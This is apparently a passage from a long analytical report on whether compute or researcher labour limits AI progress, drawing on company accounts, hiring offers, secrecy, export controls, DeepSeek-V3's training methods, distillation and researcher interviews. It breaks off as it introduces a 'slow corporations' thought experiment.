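The most direct test would be an experiment inside a large AI company. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute and comparing their progress. Random allocation matters because companies presumably give more compute to people and projects they already expect to succeed. Ho and Whitfill suggest a simpler version that varies only compute budgets.

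Such a trial would be expensive. As a cheap alternative, Cunningham's team suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, and twice as much of both. The answers would show which input companies lack most today, but they would be less useful for estimating the elasticity. With equal weights, doubling the researchers should speed up progress by 38% if the elasticity is 0.71 and by 41% if it is 1, and no manager can guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. The survey could still support Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero if managers said that doubling the researchers would add almost nothing without more compute.

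Using AI agents instead of human researchers would make much larger differences between groups affordable. Trammell suggests giving a problem such as the NanoGPT speedrun to larger and larger groups of agents and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. A developer could also vary the groups' experiment compute. With a thousand times as many agents and the same compute, the formula predicts about 5 times the pace at an elasticity of 0.71 and 32 times at an elasticity of 1, a difference that a trial could plausibly detect. The developer would then have to check the agents' discoveries in much larger models to find out whether experiments have to grow as frontier models do, and only a few companies have enough chips for that.

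## What companies' spending, pay and secrecy show

AI companies act on their beliefs about the value of researchers and chips when they divide a budget, bid for a researcher or decide whether to release a paper. These decisions are indirect evidence, since no company has published a trial that varies its researchers and chips at random. Stock-market filings in 2026 revealed more of these decisions. At the companies with usable accounts, compute takes most of the research spending, and most of that compute goes to work that comes before the final training run. Yet leading companies have also offered a few researchers enormous sums and stopped describing many of their methods, which suggests that they place some value on ideas.

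### How a budget can reveal beliefs

A developer that minimises its costs spends so that its last dollar of compute adds as much to its research as its last dollar of pay. Otherwise, it could gain by moving money from one to the other. If such a developer spends $75 million a year on research compute and $25 million on researchers, 1% more compute costs $750,000 and 1% more research labour costs $250,000, so the extra compute must add three times as much. If doubling both inputs doubles research effort, the two increases add 0.75% and 0.25% to it. Cunningham and colleagues use this result to work out each input's contribution from spending.

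A large compute bill doesn't mean compute is the binding constraint, because another $1 million would help this developer equally whether it was spent on compute or researchers. One year's budget also can't show how well researchers could replace chips. Measuring that requires seeing how the split in spending changes when prices change.

Companies don't always divide their money well, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the division would still reflect what a company believes each input adds. A chip shortage is a more serious problem, because a company that can't buy all the chips it wants at the going price will spend less on them than its beliefs would justify.

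Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's amended prospectus, which attributes a third-quarter loss mainly to two items, one of them $5.0 billion of compute bought at short notice. Such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The $5.0 billion is about half of the $9.9 billion that Sacra's *Anthropic* gives for the quarter's compute and infrastructure. A company pays such a premium only if it badly wants more chips immediately, so its long-term contract price understates what an extra chip was worth to it. However, revenue grew by 47% that quarter, and Anthropic may have needed the chips for customers rather than research.

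Bidding wars make pay harder to interpret. The most optimistic bidder usually wins, so a record offer shows how much one company valued a hire and suggests that its rivals valued them less. A company may also hire someone partly to keep them from a competitor, so the offer may exceed what it expects them to add to its own research.

Financing can also affect how a company divides its spending between chips and pay. Lenders can take a data centre as collateral but not a research team, so a company may find it easier to borrow for chips. Anthropic has signed about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and expects to incur half of that before 2031. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it may take on such obligations "based on revenue expectations that may not be realized".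 These contracts are mostly a bet on future customers, so they are poor evidence of what Anthropic thinks limits its research.

### Where the money goes

Epoch AI has divided the spending of MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic into research compute, compute for serving customers, staff and everything else. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its projections near the end of 2025 and don't separate staff from other costs.

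| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Compute for customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

MiniMax spent three times as much on research compute as on staff, and Z.ai two and a half times as much. Anthropic's ratio was at least 1.4, and probably a good deal higher, because the $2.9 billion figure for staff includes other costs. All three ratios would be higher if they counted only research staff, since the payroll also covers salespeople and managers. If these companies minimise their costs, a 1% increase in compute adds roughly two to three times as much to their research, or more, as a 1% increase in staff.

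This favours the case for compute, but only modestly, because a quarter of the combined bill is a lot to spend on staff if good ideas are freely available. A company that believed they were would employ only enough people to keep its chips in use. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing a model, so the split is not unique to two small Chinese companies.

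The later accounts in Anthropic's prospectus are more reliable than the press reports but less useful here, because they combine the costs of research and serving customers. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff at leading companies grew twofold to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Compute spending has therefore probably grown faster than headcount, but so has revenue, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the new compute went to research.

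The line between the two inputs is also becoming less clear. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. An accountant would record the chips running those agents as compute, although the agents do work that researchers or engineers used to do. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any company spends on running agents for this work, so a rising compute share of spending could mean that chips have become more important for experiments or that software has replaced some of the staff.

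### What the research compute buys

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of each company's research compute went to the final training runs of the models it released. The companies don't report this, so Denain and Wu added up the training compute of released models and converted it to dollars by dividing the number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by the chip's hourly rent.

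The chips Denain and Wu assume can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, but in practice manage perhaps a quarter of that. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost around $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allowed the rent to vary from $1.50 to $3 an hour and the chips' efficiency to vary even more widely, so their estimates have large margins of error.

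| Company | Research compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a similar ratio for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

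The remaining 77% to 90% of the money paid for generating training text and for models that the companies never released, as well as for testing ideas. Experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the money, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while people debug programs or wait for results.

For every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent about nine on working out what to train and preparing to train it. With the same money, it could in principle have made the final runs ten times as large. Part of the reason it didn't may be practical, since a much larger model costs more to serve and needs many chips in one place. But the choice also suggests that OpenAI expected more from better methods and data than from more scale, as people who emphasise ideas would predict.

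People who emphasise compute can reply that those better methods cost $4.5 billion in chips. Both descriptions are accurate, since the ideas were worth testing and testing them took compute.

The budgets suggest that companies have many ideas worth testing and can't tell which will work without expensive experiments, but they don't show how good the ideas are. A company with a long list of excellent ideas would spend heavily on experiments, and so would a company that had used up its best ideas and had to try a hundred weak ones to find a single improvement. More chips would speed up progress a lot at the first company but would mostly produce more failed experiments at the second. Records of how often experiments succeed would distinguish the two, but companies don't publish them.

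Denain and Wu also consider whether followers need fewer experiments. A company behind the frontier can learn which methods work from publications, rumours and rivals' models, so it should be able to put more of its compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share of compute it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle this, but both followers still spent most of their research compute on something other than final runs, so knowing what the leaders had achieved evidently didn't spare them most of the work.

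### What Meta was paying for

In mid-2025 Meta tried to rebuild its AI research by hiring from rivals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale.

The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted one of about $250 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, at first declined a package from Meta that could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed that account.

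Deitke's reported package comes to $62.5 million a year. At $2 per chip per hour, the same money would rent about 3,600 advanced chips all year. Meta evidently thought one more researcher was worth more than those chips, when it was already buying chips in huge numbers.

Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that the hope behind such offers was that a fairly small group of people could find the few algorithmic ideas still needed for superintelligence. He thought far more people, at least thousands, could do the work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers to individual employees, arguing that someone Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick did not deserve ten times the pay of an equally skilled colleague.

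Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave a different explanation in an interview with The Information in July 2025. He said it made sense to compete very hard for the fifty to seventy best researchers when the company was preparing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on compute. He also said that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now asked for as few people and as many chips as possible.

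Zuckerberg's argument holds even if no one has a rare idea. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, so a researcher who made all of it 2% more productive would be worth $82 million a year. The same improvement on a $40 million budget would be worth $800,000. Pay at the very top should therefore rise with companies' compute budgets even if researchers' abilities stay the same. This makes people and chips complements, so record spending on chips can lead to record pay.

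Better research taste is one way to make chips more productive. In a hypothetical case where a full test costs $10 million and one promising idea in twenty works, each success costs $200 million. A researcher whose choices succeed one time in fifteen reduces that to $150 million. Across ten successes a year, the company saves $500 million, even if the researcher contributes no original ideas. A company might therefore pay a great deal for judgement even when ideas are plentiful.

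Companies might also pay highly for practical know-how. Large training runs fail in ways that small ones don't, and people learn to prevent or repair those failures mainly by working on large runs. Only a few companies have had enough chips for that, so few people have the experience. If companies are paying for this experience, then scarce compute in earlier years made today's experts scarce, and their pay is weak evidence about whether new ideas are hard to find.

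Companies may also hire researchers to learn what their rivals have discovered. The first recruits that Zuckerberg announced in June 2025 came mostly from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is consistent with this motive, but a company looking for taste or experience would have recruited from the same places. Deitke is a more informative case because he had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its methods, and then at a start-up. Meta can't have been paying him mainly for the secrets of a leading developer. He also had little experience of the largest training runs, so the offer seems to have been mainly for his talent, including the ideas he might have in future.

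None of these explanations suggests that Meta was paying for ideas its recruits had already published, because anyone can use those without hiring their authors. The offers are evidence about the value of future ideas, judgement and unpublished knowledge, though Meta may have misjudged that value. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) noted the following April that the results of the hiring spree remained to be seen.

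### Ordinary researchers' pay

Pay is also high for researchers much less senior than Meta's famous recruits. *Keeping up with the GPTs* puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much.

Most junior researchers have no record of major discoveries, so rare ideas can't easily explain this pay gap. The gap may exist because a researcher with more chips can accomplish more, or because American technology companies have always paid better. Comparing pay at companies in the same city that have very different amounts of compute per researcher would help separate these explanations.

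By November 2026 the average cost per employee across all of Anthropic was even higher. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports $107,000 per worker per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, roughly six times as much as its staff.

Average pay that includes lawyers and salespeople is weak evidence about research. It may mostly reflect how much money the company makes from a small workforce. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports revenue per employee of roughly $14 million at Anthropic and $6.5 million at OpenAI, more than at any technology company in a list of the world's largest public firms. Companies with so much revenue per employee can afford to pay generously to keep staff in any role who might otherwise leave.

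### What companies keep secret

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size, design and main sources of training data. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it disclosed none of these, nor the training compute or method, citing competition and safety. Most leading American developers have since released their best models with similarly little detail.

Google DeepMind was slower to restrict publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had begun to hold back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and had made researchers persuade more colleagues before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers now. OpenAI had built its GPT models on the transformer design that Google published.

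The same month, Business Insider reported that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year after they left. The company kept paying them during that time. Nearly all such agreements are unenforceable in California, where many of its rivals are based.

Companies there have to use trade-secret law instead. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files before he took a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI the next month, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to obtain source code and knowledge of how xAI built its data centres so quickly. A federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise it.

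In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into a supercomputer. The secrets in Ding's case, and some of those in xAI's, concerned how to build and run large amounts of compute. They were ideas in the ordinary sense, but not the sort found in a paper about a new training method.

### Whether interchangeable ideas would be worth hiding

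Leading developers don't publish their ideas freely, so they must believe that at least some of what they know would be hard for a rival to replace. If ideas were interchangeable, a company would gain nothing by hiding one, because a rival could just as easily use another that worked equally well. Companies would guard only their chips and customers, and they would publish freely because researchers like to publish and good papers attract recruits.

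One reply is that companies lose little by keeping their methods secret. Their researchers avoid the work of writing papers and can still read everyone else's, as *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the big developers do. Even a small chance that a method matters would then justify withholding it. Secrecy also has legal advantages when authors and publishers are suing over training data. These reasons explain fairly well why companies don't publish, but not why a company would pay skilled people to do nothing for months.

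A better explanation for those contracts is that a short lead can be worth a lot of money. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would take in about $34 billion in six months. A method that raised that by 2% for the six months before rivals caught up would bring in another $680 million, far more than a year's pay for an idle researcher. So a company can have good reason to hide an idea even if others are certain to find it within six months, and its secrecy doesn't show that the idea is hard to find.

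The length of these restrictions gives a rough idea of how quickly companies expect their knowledge to lose its value. A developer that expected to keep a discovery to itself for a decade would have no reason to release the paper after six months. But this reasoning applies only to work the developer publishes, and it may never publish its best methods. British courts also enforce non-competes only if they are reasonable, which limits how long they can last.

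Secrecy is also compatible with the view that ideas are plentiful and compute is needed to find out which ones work. On that view, the valuable secret is the test result. In the earlier example, a company spends $200 million testing twenty methods to find one that works. A rival that learns which one worked can confirm it for $10 million, saving $190 million, even if all twenty were equally easy to think of and looked equally promising before the tests. A list of the nineteen failures would be almost as useful to the rival, and companies hardly ever publish those either.

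Secrecy is therefore better evidence that finding out what works is expensive than that ideas are scarce. A published paper showing that a method works at large scale can save every other developer the cost of finding that out, whereas an untested suggestion only adds to lists of candidates that are probably long already.

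## How far companies short of chips have kept up

If good methods can replace chips, developers with few chips should be able to stay close to developers with many. US export controls offer a rough natural experiment. In October 2022 the US restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it banned the weaker versions that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rules. Chinese developers have still kept within a few months of the American leaders on broad tests. They did this partly with better methods, but also by learning from American models that took enormous amounts of compute to build.

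### The size of the shortage

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that by the end of that year OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million. It has no estimates for Chinese companies, so the financial accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai are the best guide to the gap.

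Z.ai's shortage of compute comes from a lack of money as well as from export controls. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million. Anthropic spent nearly $7 billion on compute that year, which Z.ai could hardly have matched even if it had been free to buy any chip. Its shortage is therefore a poor test of what export controls achieve. It is more useful for judging whether ideas can substitute for compute, because the size of the shortage matters more there than its cause.

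### How DeepSeek trained V3

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that Nvidia made for China. The H800 calculates about as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, took about 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s, according to Josephson. V3 still scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 133.1 to the Llama model's 129.1, though the margins of error overlap, according to Epoch AI.

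Most of this elevenfold saving comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens, so V3 needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on 14.8 trillion tokens. Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token and needed 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The two models trained on nearly the same amount of text, so almost all of the difference in compute comes from Llama using 405 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion.

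The hard part was making such a sparse model work well. If the model sends most of its text to a few of its sections, or experts, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects whether the model selects it, but not how much weight its output gets. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises the bias of underused ones.

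Several other methods dealt with the hardware's limits. DualPipe, a scheduling system, has chips exchange data while they calculate, which avoids most of the delay from slow connections. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take less memory, and was the first to show that this works on a model that large. Multi-head latent attention compresses the data the model stores about earlier text, mainly to make the model cheaper to run after training.

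Dividing training compute by chip-hours gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour for both DeepSeek's model and Meta's. DeepSeek therefore got no more calculation out of each chip than Meta did, but its engineering kept slower connections between chips, and a design that needs more communication between them, from slowing training much.

Josephson says DeepSeek's most important methods work best at large scale. His team did not test mixture-of-experts, but *Towards Greater Leverage* found that its advantage grows with compute. DualPipe is useful only when a model is spread across many machines. A company with a few dozen chips would have gained much less from the same ideas, so V3 is evidence of what good methods can do for a developer that already has thousands of chips.

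The advantage also didn't last. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that matched V3's score of 133.1 with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third less than V3 used. Meta may look more efficient here than it was, because it trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one. Still, Meta is one of the world's biggest buyers of chips, and it was using the same kind of design within four months of V3's release.

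The famous $5.6 million figure for V3 is only part of its development cost, since DeepSeek states that it excludes earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the full development cost would have been between $25 million and $60 million. V3 also learned to reason partly from the outputs of a DeepSeek R1-series model, and the $10,000 that DeepSeek lists for post-training can't include the cost of building that model.

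### How many months behind

The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured their lag as the number of days between a publicly available closed model first reaching a score and the weights of a model with the same score becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days.

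Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date would cut the initial lag to 52 days. But Raschka notes that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The lag has shown no clear trend. Raschka puts it at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

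Narrower tests show a longer lag. In October 2026, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was as capable in cybersecurity as closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That summer, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had found GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, about four months behind on short tasks and seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, a task few developers are likely to train for.

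A gap in capability can be converted, very roughly, into a gap in compute. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models scored an average of 8 points below the best closed ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At Cunningham and colleagues' rate of 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of effective compute, 8 points correspond to a factor of exp(8/6.5), or about 3.4. With equally good methods, a tenfold shortage of compute should produce a gap of 15 points. If Chinese developers really trained with a tenth of the leaders' compute, something other than compute must have made up a factor of about three. The tenfold figure is inferred from spending, however, because the training compute of the newest closed models is secret.

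### Ho's three ways to make up for missing compute

In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho considers how a company short of compute could keep up. It can invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or train on the outputs of their models. Whatever it does has to help it more than it helps its rivals, because a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold if both sides become three times as efficient.

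Companies short of chips could plausibly be more inventive. Scarcity gives them a strong motive to look for savings, and they can afford to try unusual designs because a failed run wastes less money. Leading companies may prefer methods they trust, but they can test more ideas, and innovations that depend on scale are worth more to them. Ho points out that transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI. He concedes that some of these discoveries may not have needed much compute, but still thinks companies with more chips are more likely to innovate faster.

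Moonshot's progress fits his view fairly well. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, described Kimi K3 as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources", but he credited Moonshot's skill at scaling up known kinds of data, algorithms and training tasks. Moonshot's own inventions seem to have helped less. In its tests, a new way of passing information between layers saved 20% of training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25. It would take about ten independent gains of that size to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

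Copying is quicker than inventing, and rivals reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. But even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too, especially from companies that publish their models and methods, as Meta's use of mixture-of-experts suggests. Ho also cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. Market value is a very different measure, but the estimate hardly suggests that borrowed knowledge could replace nine tenths of a company's compute.

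Distillation looks more promising, because a company can train its model on the outputs of a rival's model without repeating the rival's training. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on outputs from R1, the smaller model scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against R1's 97.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 62.1% against R1's 71.5%. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed to reach these scores by a factor of several on GPQA and a hundred or more on MATH.

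He distrusts gains that vary so much between tests, and looks for models that kept a broad range of abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and human judges preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. He guesses from this patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

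Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. If each of MiniMax's alleged 10 million or more exchanges with Claude contained about 10,000 tokens, it may have collected 100 billion. At the speed DeepSeek reported for V3, training on that many tokens would take 18,000 chip-hours and cost about $36,000. Buying the text would cost $2 million at $20 per million tokens, the price Anthropic charges for the output of Claude Opus 5.5. Both sums are tiny compared with the billions that Anthropic spends on research.

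But a student model can't learn everything from a stronger model's outputs. The smallest Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 33.8% on GPQA Diamond. Lambert argues that reasoning well in many settings also takes large-scale reinforcement learning, which a company has to pay for itself. The owner of the stronger model can also restrict access to it.

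Ho concludes that the three methods together probably don't make up for a tenfold shortage, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. He estimates that distillation narrows the gap severalfold, which is close to the missing factor of three. But both numbers are rough, and the factor of three must also include anything Chinese developers gained from their own ideas.

### When more compute gave no better model

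Compute is a poor guide to which of two particular models will be better. These comparisons use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capabilities index:

| Model with more compute | Score | Model with less compute | Score | Ratio of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | 137.7 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, February 2025) | 142.0 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI, February 2025) | 137.7 | DeepSeek-V3, updated (March 2025) | 137.2 | 115 |
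| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 147.4 | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 148.2 | 86 |

Most of these startling ratios have a partial explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason at length before it answers, and GPT-4.5 cannot. Kimi K2.5 came out six months after Grok 4, and Ho thinks xAI's models were inefficient for their size. Grok 4's training compute is also a speculative estimate. The margins of error overlap in every row.

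DeepSeek's update to V3 is harder to explain away, because it raised the score from 133.1 to 137.2 in three months with no change in the recorded training compute. By the same conversion as before, that gain is equivalent to nearly doubling effective compute. The improvement must have come from post-training, which the compute figures mostly leave out.

American companies can also fall behind, even though they aren't subject to export controls. Amazon, which runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, released the open-weight model Ergo in December 2026. Raschka found that it was 175 days behind the closed frontier on release, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in his comparison, although Anthropic probably had fewer chips than OpenAI or Google DeepMind a year earlier.

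So methods, data and execution can outweigh a large difference in compute between two companies, though both may still have had less compute than they could use. OpenAI would presumably have built a better model than GPT-4.5 if it had used DeepSeek's methods on the same chips, and DeepSeek would presumably have built a better V3 with OpenAI's chips.

### What spoils the experiment

The biggest problem with this evidence is that the companies with few chips had access to the work of companies with many. If Moonshot or MiniMax learned from Claude, part of the compute behind their models is Anthropic's. Their small lag can't show how fast the field would have moved if every company had been short of chips, because there would have been no stronger model to learn from.

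Chinese companies may also have more compute than you would expect from the export rules, since some can rent chips through cloud services or buy smuggled ones. This matters less for the spending comparison, because the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai should already include what they paid to rent chips. DeepSeek also couldn't easily have hidden a much larger final run for V3. Anyone who downloads the model can count its parameters, so outsiders have to trust DeepSeek only on the amount of training text. But they can't check how many chips it used for experiments, and hidden chips there would make its researchers look more efficient than they were.

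Training aimed at popular benchmarks would make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, and Ho suspects that distilled models are especially prone to this. That would explain the longer lags in cybersecurity and furniture assembly, although Chinese developers may simply have put less work into those skills. Part of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score may also come from compute used after training. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model wrote 150 million tokens on the company's main set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models.

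A widening gap in compute would make a better test, because followers should fall further behind if compute is what holds them back. Ho guessed in April that the gap had so far stayed about the same, which would explain why the lag had too, but he expected the gap to grow as American companies opened much larger data centres. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. By December the lag had not grown on Raschka's measure, but many of the new chips may not yet have contributed to a released model.

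## What researchers report, and what changed when AI took over coding

Researchers at leading AI companies mostly say they have plenty of ideas but too little compute to test them. The best-documented statements date from 2024, before AI systems wrote most of the code at some of these companies, so 2026 is a rough test of their claim. If a shortage of programming labour had been the main limit on research, progress should have jumped when AI ended that shortage. In October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, but the following month its chief called AI's help a major factor in the company's recent gains.

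### Interviews with five researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies had replaced each employee. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much labour. They would run on additional chips, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The interviewees estimated how much sooner they would have finished a past project, and how quickly leading companies would make several years' worth of ordinary progress.

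Most of them thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said experiments were already queuing for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't speed up progress enormously. Overall, they expected progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast, though they stressed their uncertainty.

| Researcher | Speed-up of a past project | Speed-up of AI progress | Gain from using smaller experiments wherever possible |
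|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5-fold | 1.5-fold to 3-fold | 5% |
| 2 | 2-fold to 10-fold | About 3-fold | More than from removing every bug |
| 3 | 8-fold to 11-fold, possibly far more | 20-fold | 10-fold |
| 4 | 10-fold | 2.5-fold to 10-fold | Massive, but no number |
| 5 | None given | 3-fold to 10-fold | 15% to 20% |

Researchers 1 and 3, the least and most optimistic about overall progress, also disagreed most about smaller experiments. These use little compute, and coding time usually limits how many a team can run, so abundant labour would allow many more. But one interviewee warned that training on human ratings, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that tested only small models could have missed that the method works on larger ones.

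The answers barely narrow the dispute over how well labour can replace compute. If the two inputs have equal weights in the substitution formula, 900 times the labour gives a twofold speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 and a 17-fold speed-up at 0.91.

The question also steered people towards compute, because compute is the obvious candidate for what limits progress once labour is 900 times as abundant. Most of the answers therefore describe the imaginary company, and only the remark about the queue provides much evidence about what limited research in 2024. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' professional networks. Forethought considers it most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

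### Ten times the compute

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini team, gave a more direct estimate in a podcast interview. He thought the Gemini programme would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute", a remark quoted in Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

Douglas's fivefold speed-up from ten times the compute implies that each 1% of extra compute makes the programme about 0.7% faster, because 10^0.7 is about 5. If compute were the only limit, the speed-up should be tenfold. The 0.7 is close to compute's share of research spending, which Ho and Whitfill put at about two thirds. If each 1% of extra labour adds the remaining 0.3%, ten times as many equally good researchers would double the pace. However, Douglas was guessing, and part of his fivefold gain may come from larger training runs rather than faster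 research.

In the same interview, he said that many researchers have long lists of ideas to try, and that the hard part is choosing among them with imperfect information, because changes that help a small model can harm a large one. Alex Paino described the same problem when discussing GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations look good only at small scale. Both accounts suggest that researchers have plenty of untested ideas but few that are known to work at scale.

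Inference Magazine goes further, arguing that compute for experiments, not the number of researchers, limits AI companies. AI systems doing research would also need chips, so it argues that a company should run them only if their ideas were better than those of its best people. But researchers also write code, fix bugs and analyse results. An AI system with no original ideas could still justify the chips it uses if it did that work well enough to prevent wasted experiments.

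### The slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask how much worse a company would do with plenty of chips but very little labour. They compare three imaginary companies that each have the same total compute, equal to one H100 chip running for 10 million years.

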